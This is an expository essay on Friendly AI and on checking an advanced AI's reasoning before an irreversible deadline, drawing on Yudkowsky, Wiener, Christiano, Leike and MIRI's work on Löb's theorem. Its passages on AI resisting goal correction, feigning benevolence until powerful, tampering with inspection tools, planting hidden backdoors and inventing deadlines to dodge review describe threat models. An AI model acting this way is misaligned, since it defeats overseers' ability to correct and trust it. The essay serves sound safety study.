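# Friendly AI and the problem of checking a machine's reasoning in time

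## The Friendly AI project and what it means to check an AI's reasoning

Friendly AI is Eliezer Yudkowsky's name for a superhuman artificial intelligence that reliably acts for the good of humanity. Yudkowsky, an American writer and AI theorist, helped found the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000, which was renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. Most researchers now discuss the same aim as "AI alignment", the effort to make an AI's aims and conduct match what people want or would endorse.

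People would want such a machine mainly because it could reason better than they can. It would therefore help them most on questions where they cannot follow its reasoning, or cannot follow it before they have to decide. On those questions they would be acting largely on trust. An early and still unsettled problem in the Friendly AI literature is how far they could replace that trust with checking in the time they have.

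### An aim that survives self-improvement

*Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) defines a Friendly AI as one that makes plans in the real world and whose actions benefit people and do not harm them. The definition does not specify what inside the machine would produce this behavior. It covers both systems that have only just become able to plan and whatever they later become, and most of the difficulty comes from that growth. Yudkowsky thought an AI that can rewrite its own program might go from roughly human ability to something far beyond it within weeks or even hours. He ruled out any safeguard that depends on the machine staying unintelligent or believing something false, because it might work very well for a while but would eventually fail.

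He took his standard of caution from engineering. A careful engineer designing a toll bridge assumes ten times the expected traffic, most of it heavy trucks, whereas a careful investor in the bridge assumes half the expected traffic. For AI, the engineer's caution means assuming that the machine's intelligence, world-view and philosophy will all change drastically, that it could probably hide bad intentions if it tried, and that its programmers have made fundamental philosophical mistakes.

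Yudkowsky expected the programmers to be wrong about something important, so he wanted a machine that would let them correct the mistake. An AI that treats its final goals as correct by definition would resist this. Suppose it has three such goals and the programmers want to delete one. The AI predicts that its future self will pursue only two of the goals if it allows the deletion, and all three if it blocks it. Blocking is better by its current goals, so it blocks. Yudkowsky's solution was to have the machine treat its goals as hypotheses about what is really Friendly, and the programmers' statements as evidence. A correction is then new information, which the machine has no reason to resist. He added that uncertainty about goals would not be enough by itself, because a badly built machine might come to care only about the signal that adjusts its goals and start producing that signal itself.

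He wanted a Friendly AI to do more than obey corrections. An ideal one, as he described it, would do the right thing even if all its programmers were wrong about what that was, and people would have more reason to trust its philosophy than its makers'. This makes checking harder, because programmers who tested the machine by asking whether it agreed with them would mark it down wherever its judgment was better than theirs.

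Yudkowsky called parts of the 2001 design very tentative and later asked people to redirect their links from it to a newer chapter, but the core of the definition lasted. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues, 2010), a paper for the Singularity Institute, described Friendly AI as AI with benevolent motivations that are "reliably stable under self-improvement". It gives the example of Gandhi, who does not want people to die and so refuses a pill that would make him want to kill them. An AI with good aims should likewise refuse any change to itself that would spoil those aims. The argument assumes that the AI correctly foresees what each change will do, perhaps through a million changes in a row. The same stability would protect a bad aim just as well, as the machine with three goals shows.

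### From Friendly AI to alignment

The name "Friendly AI" went out of use quickly. In October 2013 Yudkowsky was still planning to write a list of "open problems in Friendly AI", according to Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013). A contributor to the online thread *When was the term AI alignment coined* found "Friendly AI" in drafts of MIRI's research agenda as late as 23 October 2014, and "aligned AI" in its place by 20 November. It is less clear who suggested the new word. The same contributor remembers that it was Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, but another person on the thread asked Russell, who said he had not coined the name. According to a history in a second thread, *Who else prefers AI alignment to AI safety*, "AI alignment" came from the phrase "the value alignment problem" in an essay Russell published in November 2014, and only really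 spread in 2018, when a newsletter and a research forum both adopted it.

Most of the subject is now called "alignment", though that term can also mean something narrower than "Friendly AI" did. An AI that does what its operator intends may still be a poor choice to put in charge of anything lasting. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has written on these questions for many years, drew a similar distinction before the new term came into use. In *Three Approaches to “Friendliness”*, a post from August 2013 or earlier, he used "AI safety" for the task of making sure that a particular AI does not cause a disaster, which depends on the kind of AI people build. He used "Friendly AI" for the question of which AI to build if it is going to shape the whole long-run future, and he thought people could already foresee most of the problems in answering it. A traffic-control system is safe if it causes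 no crashes, so its designers don't need moral philosophy. But an AI that permanently decides how the world's resources are used needs to know which outcomes are valuable, and Dai argued that this involves the philosophy of mind, decision theory and most of the rest of philosophy.

Dai described the goal as avoiding "astronomical waste", meaning the loss of value on a cosmic scale. One reader objected that the phrase assumes an ethics in which more happy lives are always better, and that someone who cared mainly about preventing suffering would reject it. Dai answered that an AI built to prevent suffering on that scale would need answers to the same philosophical questions. That seems right, so his distinction does not depend on his own moral views. For such questions, Yudkowsky proposed coherent extrapolated volition, under which an AI would act on what people would want if they knew more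 and had thought longer.

### Conclusions and the ways of checking them

Checking a conclusion means establishing that it is right without relying on trust in whoever produced it. The methods vary a good deal from one conclusion to another.

Some conclusions can be proved. Euclid's argument that there is no largest prime number takes half a page, and a reader can check it without trusting Euclid. Other conclusions need an experiment. To find out whether a new drug lowers blood pressure, doctors give it to some patients and a placebo to others and compare the two groups. The drug takes weeks to work, however quickly someone thought of it. Only the outcome can settle a third kind of conclusion. Engineers may claim that a store for nuclear waste will stay sealed for ten thousand years. They can test the metal of the canisters and study the rock, and the results should raise or lower their confidence,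 but nobody can observe the ten thousand years in advance.

Finally, much of philosophy has no agreed method for settling questions. For example, philosophers have argued for decades about whether a future with very many moderately happy people is better than one with far fewer people who are all very happy, and they also disagree about what would settle the question. If an AI gave an answer, people could read its arguments but couldn't run a test to check it.

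Dai pointed to philosophers' slow progress, over decades and sometimes centuries, as evidence of how hard such questions are, and to the lack of any opportunity for trial and error. Yudkowsky was more hopeful. He imagined a planet where two factions fight bitterly over which side of the road to drive on. Both want fewer accidents, and each believes its own side is safer, so accident figures could settle what looks like a moral dispute. Some real disputes surely involve a good deal of this kind of factual disagreement. But he admitted that he could not think of an interesting one that people had argued entirely in such terms, and there is still no agreed method for resolving whatever disagreement remains once the facts are known.

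Practical advice usually combines different kinds of claims, so checking its calculations verifies only part of it. A recommendation to build a dam, for example, contains calculations, claims about concrete that a laboratory can test, a forecast of floods over the next century, and a judgement that the dam justifies moving a village.

### The conclusion, the reasoning and the system

When people cannot check a conclusion directly, they may still be able to examine the reasoning behind it, or the system that did the reasoning. Suppose that Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, proposes a move. A strong player can check the conclusion by looking for a better move, check the reasoning by going through the lines of play the machine considered, or check the system by studying its program. Yudkowsky and colleagues observed that nobody could tell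 by inspecting Deep Blue that it would beat Kasparov, but that an inspection might show that it searches for winning positions rather than losing ones.

Friendly AI researchers hoped for strong guarantees about what a machine is trying to do, without guarantees that any particular plan will work. Proofs of safety are the most demanding version of this idea. Even if the project fully succeeded, a machine that sincerely tries to help could hold a false theory, and establishing its good intentions would not show whether the theory was true. Checking that each step of its reasoning is valid would not be enough either, because valid steps from a false premise can lead to a false conclusion. Good conduct also does not show that the system is safe. Yudkowsky and colleagues warned that an unsafe AI might pretend to be benevolent until it was powerful enough to stop pretending.

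Yudkowsky (2006), in a draft chapter for the book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, described a further limit on inspection that comes from the theory of computation. No general method can decide, for every possible program, what function the program computes, even when the function is as simple as multiplication. Engineers can still build chips that multiply reliably because they choose designs they understand. Yudkowsky feared that people would instead build AI by gradually accumulating methods that worked, without anyone understanding the whole. The large neural networks behind current AI come fairly close to this, since their developers train them on data and do not write out their workings.

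In 2001, Yudkowsky had also considered how much work it would take to check a system's entire history. His "flight recorder" would log every input to the AI and every change to its code, with exact timing, on hardware that always behaves the same way given the same inputs. People could then rebuild the AI's state at any past moment and search, for as long as they liked, for the instant at which it decided to conceal something. But a full replay would need as much computing as the AI had used since it first ran, and Yudkowsky estimated that replaying a three-year-old project might take another three years. The replay would confirm only that nothing unrecorded had got in. To find a hidden plan, people would need analysis tools they had built without any help from the AI, because it might have tampered with any tools it helped build.

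He expected the recorder to relieve anxiety far more than it reduced risk, and thought only very rich projects could afford it. As a cheaper substitute, he proposed that part of the AI write a readable summary of the AI's thoughts to a record the AI could not alter. This helps only if the wish to conceal appears in the summary, in a form people recognise, before the AI begins concealing.

### Where the time pressure comes from

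A three-year check does little harm if nothing happens in the meantime. Time pressure arises when waiting has serious consequences, which can come from the machine's speed, from rivals, or from the world at large.

Yudkowsky and colleagues argued in 2010 that the first AI with humanlike research ability might become a superintelligence, an AI that reasons much better than the best people in nearly every field, before researchers and policy-makers could prepare adequate safety measures. A person who spent one minute reviewing each of the million code changes they describe, working eight hours a day and 250 days a year, would need a little over eight years to finish.

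Rivals matter because a careful project may lose to a careless one. The same paper warned of an arms race in AI that the competitor most willing to give up safety for speed might win, and doubted that governments could easily enforce a treaty against it. In 2001, Yudkowsky had included this danger in his standard for a finished design. He wrote that the risk a project could remove by waiting for a better version should be small compared with the risk of catastrophe in the meantime from advanced weapons or somebody else's unfriendly AI. The standard therefore requires less checking as these outside dangers grow. A reader who replied to *Three Approaches to “Friendliness”* thought that such dangers accounted for most of the project's difficulty, since without them people could take as long as they needed.

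An epidemic or a rising river can impose a deadline even when no one is competing, and however slowly the machine thinks. A deadline leaves people less time to check the machine's reasoning, and they may also check it less well, because Yudkowsky noted that many of the known biases in human judgement grow stronger under time pressure.

### The thirty-day example

The following case is invented, and it serves to compare the various proposals for checking an AI in time.

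A group of governments consults an AI that has advised them well on smaller matters. The AI reports that a large part of the climate system is close to collapse and recommends a planetary-scale intervention to prevent it. The intervention cannot be undone once it has begun, and the AI says it must begin within thirty days to work. The advice rests on a new theory of the climate, which the AI developed and has written out in full. It also rests on a judgement that harming some regions is worth accepting for the sake of other regions and of people not yet born. The leading climate scientists estimate that checking the theory would take two years.

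## Why checking in time looks hard in principle

The worry about time is older than the Friendly AI project. Norbert Wiener, the MIT mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), described it in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). He granted that people can perhaps eventually understand any machine they build. But this might take them years or even generations. The machine would have finished its task long before then, and their criticism of it "may be ineffective until long after it is relevant". This can happen even if the machine is no more intelligent than its operators, as long as it is faster.

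Wiener pointed to checkers programs of the late 1950s that, after ten to twenty hours of play, could beat their programmers with tactics the programmers had not foreseen. Those programmers lost only a game, but Wiener also imagined a bottle factory whose owner programs it for maximum output and goes bankrupt, because he should have stopped making bottles six months before he learned that they were unsaleable. The owner could have switched the factory off on any day, but he did not know he had a reason to. Wiener compared this to ataxia, a condition in which a patient's muscles work but he falls over because he cannot feel what position they are in.

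Wiener's gravest example was a machine that learns to wage nuclear war. It could not learn from real wars, because fighting enough of them to teach it would probably wipe out humanity, so it would have to learn from war games. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win by those rules and destroy the country. Wiener concluded that people who start a process too fast to interrupt and impossible to reverse should be quite sure beforehand that they have given the machine the right purpose.

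The machines he had in mind act by themselves. An AI that only advises has to wait for people to decide, so its speed alone does no harm. The difficulty returns when people must decide by a deadline and checking the advice would take longer than that.

### The argument step by step

For advice of this kind, the argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. An advanced AI is most useful on questions where it reasons better than people do.
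2. On those questions, people cannot check its conclusions directly before they have to decide.
3. Waiting until they can check has a serious cost.
4. Some of the actions it recommends are irreversible, so people cannot correct an error afterwards.
5. Therefore, on those questions, people must either forgo the benefit or act on trust.

Strictly, the conclusion does not depend on irreversibility, but irreversibility makes trust dangerous. Acting on trust is fairly safe when people can correct mistakes later, as when they follow a stranger's directions.

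The claim about usefulness is too strong. People benefit a great deal from machines on tasks they could do themselves, only more slowly, and a bilingual reader can check a machine's translation of a letter in a few minutes. In his essay *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky gave a reason for thinking that such uses will not be enough. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, an AI with at least human ability across most fields.) He expects that two years after one group can build an AI capable of destroying the world, five others will be able to do the same. He argues that a careful group must therefore use its own AI for a "pivotal act", one large enough to stop anyone else from building a dangerous AI. His usual example is destroying all the world's GPUs, the chips on which most AI runs. He does not recommend this, and uses it only to give a rough idea of how powerful the AI would need to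 be.

If people already knew how to carry out a pivotal act, they would not need the AI. Its plan must therefore rely on facts they do not have, so they cannot work out everything the plan will do. Yudkowsky concludes that no output of an AI is both powerful enough to be pivotal and simple enough for people to check before they use it. He compares them to someone in the thirteenth century studying the design of an air conditioner. The design is complete and correct, but it uses laws of physics that nobody yet knows, so the reader cannot see why the air should come out cold. That reader could at least build the device and feel the air, but nobody can try out a pivotal act in that way.

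In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), Paul Christiano, who then ran the non-profit Alignment Research Center, rejects the idea that everything depends on one act. He argues that well-behaved AIs could reduce the danger through many smaller contributions, such as better alignment research and convincing demonstrations of what a badly aligned system does. He also expects AIs to carry out large projects by combining smaller tasks on which they have had quick feedback. If so, people could gain much of the benefit of advanced AI by checking modest pieces of work, without judging one enormous plan. The premise would then be false as a general statement about usefulness, though it still holds in the thirty-day example, where the whole benefit depends on a single decision.

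### One try and a limited time

Yudkowsky also claims that people must get alignment right on the "first critical try", the first time they run an AI that could kill everyone if its aims were wrong. They can experiment with weaker systems beforehand and learn from failures, but nobody would survive to learn from a fatal one. The two-year lead over other groups adds a deadline. He thinks either limit alone, a single try with unlimited time or a deadline with unlimited safe retries, would be a terrible challenge by historical standards.

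Yudkowsky thinks ordinary human science could solve every difficulty on his list if it had a hundred years and unlimited retries. He also thinks that if a textbook arrived from a century in the future with all the simple ideas that work, people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. His example of such an idea comes from neural networks. For decades most networks used the sigmoid, a complicated function that passed training signals poorly through many layers. Its replacement, which outputs the larger of its input and zero, works much better, but researchers took decades to discover it and adopt it widely. Yudkowsky is therefore pessimistic about what people can find out in the time and number of attempts they have, but he sets no limit on what they could eventually understand. Wiener had made much the same concession.

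Christiano accepts that there will be a first critical try, but thinks Yudkowsky often wrongly infers from this that people can learn nothing useful beforehand. Researchers can, for instance, study weaker AIs that change their behaviour to appear better aligned than they are, well before any AI could do so with fatal results. He worries that nothing will force developers to finish this research, since they can build valuable products without it. He thinks having only one try makes the problem much harder for institutions but only somewhat harder for science.

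### Whether checking is easier than producing

People can sometimes check an answer they could never have found. *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (Cook, 2024) gives a clear example. If someone multiplies two prime numbers of a thousand digits each and shares only the product, recovering the primes is practically impossible, but anyone who is given them can confirm the answer in a split second by multiplying. If all of an AI's conclusions were like this, people could check them no matter how much better the AI was at reasoning.

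Christiano thinks most practical work is somewhat like this. He writes that in research and development, verification is "much, much easier than generation in virtually every domain", and he thinks Yudkowsky is probably wrong, and clearly overconfident, to claim that people could not check an AI's pivotal plans. In *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022), Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, takes a similar view. He points out that spectators can follow who is winning a match they could not play in, and that buyers can compare smartphones they could not build.

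His most interesting evidence comes from NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference that once sent the same papers to two separate committees. Writing such a paper takes at least a thousand hours, by his estimate, while four three-hour reviews take twelve. The committees agreed on whether to accept a paper 77% of the time, which is some evidence that reviewers can detect quality in a small fraction of the time it takes to produce. But two committees that each accepted a quarter of the papers at random would agree 62.5% of the time, and agreement does not show that either committee was right. A method on which two sets of experts differ in 23% of cases is useful for choosing conference papers but would be a poor basis for an irreversible decision.

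John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, traces most of his differences with Christiano to this question in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024). He believes that if he researched almost any object in his house in depth, from the keyboard to the refrigerator, he would find faults he had never noticed and would gladly have paid to avoid. Manufacturers have little reason to remove faults that buyers do not notice. He expects alignment work that people delegate to AI to go wrong in the same way, because they do not know what to look for. His view of household goods is an impression, and he offers no survey to support it. One reader replied that when he learns more about popular products, he mostly discovers merits he had not known about. A buyer also needs only a refrigerator that is worth its price, not the best possible one.

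The disagreement is partly about which property people are checking. Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, says the code behind a website like Instagram takes engineers years to write but is easy to check, because anyone can quickly see whether the site works. That test can miss security holes. According to a comment under Wentworth's post, a customer who receives a large piece of code from a contractor cannot readily tell whether it has any. He could use software that proves programs correct, but he would first have to state exactly what he wants, which may take as much work as writing the code.

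Research plans are harder to classify. Suppose an AI proposes a five-year programme for making its successors honest, but the programme relies on an honesty test that a skilled liar would also pass. If a colleague points this out, a reviewer can probably confirm it within the hour. Leike similarly says in his talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* that people are not good at finding all the bugs in a program, but can much more easily judge whether a bug that a language model points out is real. Without such help, the reviewer has to find the flaw herself, and even then she does not know whether there are others. To approve the plan, she must establish that nothing serious is wrong with it anywhere, whereas a single multiplication rules out every possible error in the case of the two primes.

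Leike acknowledges exceptions of this sort, especially when someone has designed the work to deceive. A malicious AI could plant a hidden weakness in another model just by controlling the random numbers used in that model's training, and a reviewer who didn't know this was possible would miss it. He thinks that when code is too dangerous to run, rewriting it from scratch may be easier than finding a flaw someone has hidden in it.

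He also appeals to computer science. Most computer scientists believe that for many problems, a computer can check a proposed solution quickly but cannot find one quickly. However, these problems belong to a class defined by being easy to check, so they are weak evidence about problems outside it. For example, it is easy to write a program that eventually stops, but no general method can decide for every program whether it will. A buyer can avoid this problem by refusing any program whose behaviour is not obvious and asking for a simpler one. The governments in the thirty-day example could likewise refuse any theory they cannot check in a month, but they would then lose whatever the theory had to offer, which is one of the two outcomes the argument predicts.

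Christiano and Leike could be right that checking is easier than producing, but that might not help with a decision that has a deadline. Suppose human scientists would have needed fifty years to devise the AI's climate theory and can check it in two. Checking is then 25 times quicker than devising the theory, but it still takes about 24 times as long as the thirty days the governments have.

### How sure people would have to be

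If the governments cannot finish the check, they have to decide how much confidence in the theory would justify acting without it. Suppose that acting gains *B* if the theory is right and loses *L* if it is wrong, both compared with doing nothing, and let *p* be the probability that the theory is right. On average, acting then brings *pB* − (1 − *p*)*L*. This is greater than zero only if

*p* > *L* / (*B* + *L*).

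When the possible loss equals the possible gain, the governments should act if the theory is more likely right than wrong. When the loss is 999 times the gain, they need a probability above 99.9% that the theory is right. That ratio is extreme here, since preventing the collapse would be an enormous gain. It would suit an intervention that might, if the theory is wrong, end human life or permanently ruin farming almost everywhere. Governments that feared something milder could accept a lower probability. *B* and *L* also depend on how much weight the governments give to different regions and to people not yet born, and philosophers have no agreed test for setting those weights.

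The governments might hope to reach the required confidence through the AI's track record. If the AI were wrong in 0.1% of cases, the probability that it would get *n* independent cases right in a row would be 0.999 multiplied by itself *n* times. This falls below 5% when *n* reaches 2,995. An unbroken record of about 3,000 checked cases would therefore show, with 95% confidence, that its error rate was under 0.1%. If each case took two years to check, as the climate theory would, 100 teams working side by side would need about 60 years. The same calculation gives smaller numbers where the possible loss is smaller:

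| Possible loss as a multiple of the gain | Probability required | Cases without an error | Time for 100 teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 90% | 29 | 2 years |
| 99 | 99% | 299 | 6 years |
| 999 | 99.9% | 2,995 | 60 years |

Even the time in the lowest row is far longer than thirty days, so the record would have to exist before the emergency began. A single error along the way would raise the number of cases from 3,000 to about 4,700.

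Some readers will find 95% confidence too strict a standard. They could instead start by treating every possible error rate as equally likely and revise that view after each case. A rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace then gives the probability that the next case is right after *n* successes as (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). That probability passes 99.9% after about 1,000 cases, which would take the teams 20 years. People who already had good grounds for trusting the AI would need even fewer cases, but those grounds would have to come from something other than its record.

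### Whether a record carries over

These figures assume that the teams catch every error. If they missed half of them, 3,000 clean results would support only the claim that the error rate is under 0.2%. The cases must also be independent. If all 3,000 theories rested on one model of how clouds form, checking them would mostly test that model repeatedly. Finally, the AI must stay the same throughout. Its developers would surely replace it many times over 60 years, and one version's record is weaker evidence about the next.

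The most doubtful assumption is that the checked cases resemble the new one. The AI in the thirty-day example has advised well on smaller matters, and a record of that kind is fairly easy to check. If each small piece of advice took a team a week to check, 100 teams could check 3,000 of them in 30 weeks. But the governments would still have to assume that an AI that is reliable about, say, local flood defences is equally reliable about a new theory of the whole climate.

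In *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure* (2022), Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, explains why it is unusually risky to predict an AI's behaviour from tests. A test crash gives a fairly good idea of what will happen to a car in a real crash, but tests of an AI may not carry over in this way. An AI that appears honest may only have become better at hiding dishonesty, as the cyclist Lance Armstrong hid his drug use through seven Tour de France victories. It may behave well only until people can no longer shut it down, a pretence that Yudkowsky and colleagues had warned of in 2010. Researchers may also have to study systems too limited to show the behaviour that worries them, and what they learn about roughly human-level AI may not hold for far more capable systems.

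Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, illustrate the point about power in *A Closer Look at Before and After*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They imagine testing whether a colleague called Bob would make a good dictator by letting him play dictator of his town. Bob knows that the townspeople can still beat him up and take the job away, so his good behaviour is poor evidence of what he would do with an army. An AI with bad aims would have a similar reason to give excellent advice three thousand times. Even a long record of good behaviour on small matters would not distinguish it from an honest AI if it was waiting for a large opportunity to pursue those aims.

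An honest source can also fail in a new setting. The same supplement gives the example of Newton's mechanics, which had correctly predicted an immense range of events before astronomers noticed that Mercury's orbit differed slightly from its predictions. Anyone who relied on that record to send cargo to a distant planet at close to the speed of light would have failed, because the theory breaks down at such speeds. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that a regulator in that position would have dared to refuse permission over one small anomaly. A planet-wide intervention could likewise take the climate outside the range in which scientists have tested any theory.

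### Understanding in place of a record

Engineers can normally open a bridge to traffic without first building thousands of identical ones, because they can predict how it will behave from their knowledge of steel, loads and soil. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that designers of space probes sometimes succeed on the first attempt for the same reason, even though they cannot fully reproduce flight conditions on Earth. The 60 years therefore result from relying on the record alone. If people understood how the AI reasons and where its methods fail, they could start with much more confidence and need far fewer cases.

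People could also do much of this work before an emergency, because they can study the AI for years before it produces the climate theory. Wiener recommended something similar when he wrote that human understanding of machines should develop in step with what the machines can do. How useful this early study is depends on how much people can learn from the machine's internals. Yudkowsky doubts that they can learn much from current neural networks, and adds that finding a dangerous plan inside one AI would not show anyone how to build a more powerful AI without such a plan. Christiano thinks Yudkowsky is unreasonably pessimistic here and mostly ignorant of the current state of the research, but agrees that the problem looks hard.

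Suppose the research succeeds and the governments know that their AI is honest and generally careful. An honest AI can still hold a false theory, so they would also need to know whether its methods are reliable on this subject. Understanding the AI would give them more reason to believe its theory, but how much more depends on how closely the climate problem resembles problems where people know those methods work.

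### Smaller steps and doubtful deadlines

The governments could also reduce what they stand to lose. Suppose engineers find a limited version of the intervention that people can stop at any time. It would bring a tenth of the full gain if the theory is right, and lose no more than that amount if the theory is wrong. The probability that the theory is right would then need to be only 50%, rather than 99.9%, to justify acting. The governments would also learn something from the attempt. Even without such a version, they can build equipment and train crews during the thirty days, then abandon these preparations if the check turns up an error.

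Trying a smaller step first works only if that step is reversible, and with a system as complicated as the climate, the AI's unchecked theory may be the best available guide to whether it is. Some actions also have no smaller version. Yudkowsky remarks that nobody gets a thousand failed tries at destroying all the world's GPUs, because people will notice. The problem of resemblance also remains, since the smaller version may succeed for reasons that do not hold at full scale.

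The deadline deserves separate scrutiny, because the governments have it only from the AI. It follows from the same theory that they have not been able to check. The theory could be right about the coming collapse and wrong about the thirty days, in which case they could complete the two-year check and still act in time. Let *q* be the probability that the deadline is real, supposing that the rest of the theory is right. If the check is reliable and waiting costs nothing except a missed deadline, acting at once is better than waiting only if

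*p* > *L* / (*qB* + *L*).

With *L* = 999*B* and an even chance that the deadline is real, the required probability rises from 99.9% to about 99.95%. This halves the tolerable error rate, so the number of consecutive error-free cases needed to establish it doubles to about 6,000, or 120 years of work for the 100 teams.

An AI that wanted to avoid a check would also have a reason to invent a deadline, so the governments should look for independent evidence of the deadline. If ocean temperatures and ice measurements from several countries already showed a rapid change, the governments would have some reason to hurry, whatever they thought of the theory. Scientists might well be able to examine those measurements within the month.

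Some deadlines exist regardless of what the AI says. The deadline in *AGI Ruin* comes from rival groups. Yudkowsky argues that an agreement among the most powerful of them would delay it but not remove it, unless progress in computer hardware and software stopped completely worldwide.

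## Proving the design safe before it runs

People who cannot check an AI's decisions in time might be able to check the AI itself before it makes any. A proof about how the AI chooses, finished before anyone switched the AI on, would cover every later decision, including one due within thirty days. The proof could take ten years without delaying any of those decisions. Around 2014, MIRI based much of its research on a version of this hope.

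Soares and Fallenstein (2014) argued in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* that when a failure could be catastrophic, extensive testing and a gut feeling that the system will keep working are not enough. They wanted a formal understanding of why the system should behave well, which meant stating exactly what problem it is meant to solve and then explaining why this particular system should solve it. The explanation would have to wait for a practical design, but work on the problem statement could begin at once.

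MIRI took computer chess as its model. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no mere machine could play chess, because each step of a calculation follows necessarily from the last, while no chess move follows necessarily from the position. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal player that searches the tree of all possible continuations. No computer can search the whole tree, but Shannon's description shows what a practical program is approximating, and so why its shortcuts might work. MIRI wanted a similar foundation for general intelligence before anyone built a generally intelligent machine.

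### Trusting a successor that nobody can predict

An AI that improves itself is soon no longer the system people checked. A safety proof would have to cover its successors too, so the first AI must judge them reliably.

Existing methods can prove that a military drone obeys certain rules of engagement. Soares and Fallenstein thought it would be a different problem to prove something similar about an artificial general running a whole war, which would have far more freedom and could devise strategies nobody expected. An AI designing a more intelligent successor faces the same difficulty. If it could work out everything the successor would do, it would already be as intelligent as the successor. They called this the Vingean principle, after the writer Vernor Vinge, who stressed how hard it is for people to predict minds greater than their own.

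The AI must therefore reason about its successor in general terms, much as a chess fan can expect Deep Blue to win without knowing its moves. Fallenstein and Soares wrote a paper on such reasoning, which they called "Vingean reflection"; MIRI's *New report* (2015) summarises the paper. The usual model of rational choice is little help, because an agent must compare the consequences of each option, and the consequences of building a successor include everything the successor does. Fallenstein and Soares instead studied agents that rely on formal proofs. They thought real AIs were unlikely to base their behaviour entirely on proofs, but considered such agents the best available model of abstract reasoning.

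### Löb's theorem

In this model, an agent uses a formal system *S*, a fixed set of axioms and rules strong enough for ordinary arithmetic. Logicians can encode statements about proofs as statements about numbers, so *S* can prove things about what *S* proves. The German logician Martin Löb showed in 1955 that this ability has a surprising limit:

*If S proves "if S proves φ, then φ", then S proves φ.*

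The statement in quotation marks says only that a proof of φ in *S* can be relied on. One might expect *S* to prove this for every φ, true or false. According to the theorem, a consistent *S* can do so only where it already proves φ itself. The argument has five steps:

1. Logicians can construct a sentence ψ that *S* proves equivalent to "if *S* proves ψ, then φ".
2. Suppose *S* proves ψ. Then *S* proves "if *S* proves ψ, then φ". It also proves that it proves ψ, since confirming a given proof is a mechanical task. So *S* proves φ. All this reasoning is itself possible within *S*, which therefore proves "if *S* proves ψ, then *S* proves φ".
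3. By assumption, *S* proves "if *S* proves φ, then φ". Combined with the previous step, this gives "if *S* proves ψ, then φ".
4. That sentence is equivalent to ψ, so *S* proves ψ.
5. *S* then also proves that it proves ψ, and φ follows from the third step.

If φ is an obvious falsehood, such as 0 = 1, the statement "if *S* proves φ, then φ" means that *S* is consistent. A consistent *S* therefore cannot prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

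### Why the agent cannot approve its successor

Consider an agent that acts only when it has proved in *S* that the action is safe. It is deciding whether to build a faster successor that follows the same rule and uses the same system.

1. Before building the successor, the agent must prove in *S* that whatever the successor does will be safe.
2. It can read the successor's program, so it can prove that the successor takes an action *b* only if *S* proves that *b* is safe.
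3. To conclude that *b* really is safe, it needs the statement "if *S* proves that *b* is safe, then *b* is safe".
4. It cannot predict which actions the successor will choose, so it needs this statement for every possible action, including the dangerous ones.
5. By Löb's theorem, *S* proves the statement about *b* only if it also proves that *b* is safe. If *S* proved it for every action, it would prove that every action is safe, including releasing a deadly virus.

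A reliable *S* does not prove this, so the agent cannot approve the successor, even though it relies on proofs in *S* for everything it does itself. It would refuse even an exact copy of itself that ran a little faster.

In the online exchange *Here’s a concrete way you could try to get stable self-modification*, one participant suggested requiring a safety proof for every proposed modification. He accepted that this would exclude some modifications that are safe but not provably so, but did not think that very restrictive. Another participant replied that MIRI had started from exactly this strategy and that the difficulty was a different one. The Löbian obstacle, as MIRI called it, rules out whole classes of ordinary and useful successors, because the agent cannot endorse the kind of reasoning they would use.

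Designers could add a rule that successors using *S* are acceptable. They would have good reason to do so if they believed on other grounds that *S* is reliable, since Löb's theorem limits only what *S* can prove about itself. But the rule would cover only the successors they had described in advance, and a self-improving AI might well try to change how it reasons.

### Partial ways round

The agent can approve a successor that uses a weaker system if *S* can prove that system reliable. That successor could then approve only one with a still weaker system. With ten systems, each weaker than the last, the process would end after ten generations, which makes it a poor basis for an AI that might change itself a million times.

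In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) looked for agents that approve building very similar agents with similar goals, so that the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor. They found partial remedies, but no satisfactory one. According to the post *a simple model of the loebstacle*, the strongest remedies make the reasoning inconsistent, while weaker ones can lead to endless procrastination. Suppose an agent's goal is that somebody eventually refuels a generator. It trusts its successor to do this, so it leaves the job until tomorrow. The successor trusts its own successor in the same way, and nobody ever refuels the generator.

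Another possibility is to give up certainty. Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford, pointed out in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. However, Soares and Fallenstein reported that many of the same obstacles reappeared in early attempts at a probabilistic logic.

The best-known later result is logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at MIRI published in 2016. It assigns probabilities to mathematical statements not yet proved or disproved, and treats those probabilities as prices in a betting market. The prices count as reasonable if no bettor with limited computing power can exploit them to win an unlimited amount while risking only a limited amount. Such a reasoner gradually arrives at accurate beliefs about its own future beliefs, without the usual paradoxes of self-reference.

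The guarantee covers only the long run, as such a reasoner's beliefs gradually improve. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) notes that the early beliefs can be almost anything, because the reasoner has not yet had time to think. The guarantee therefore does not establish how good the beliefs will be on a particular date, which is a serious gap for a decision with a deadline.

Demski and his co-authors also prove new tiling results about agents that choose whatever action they would have wanted to commit to beforehand, a rule Wei Dai proposed in 2009. In their most interesting theorem, the agent knows that its later self will follow this rule but, as the Vingean principle requires, doesn't know which actions the rule will select. Under several assumptions, the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself.

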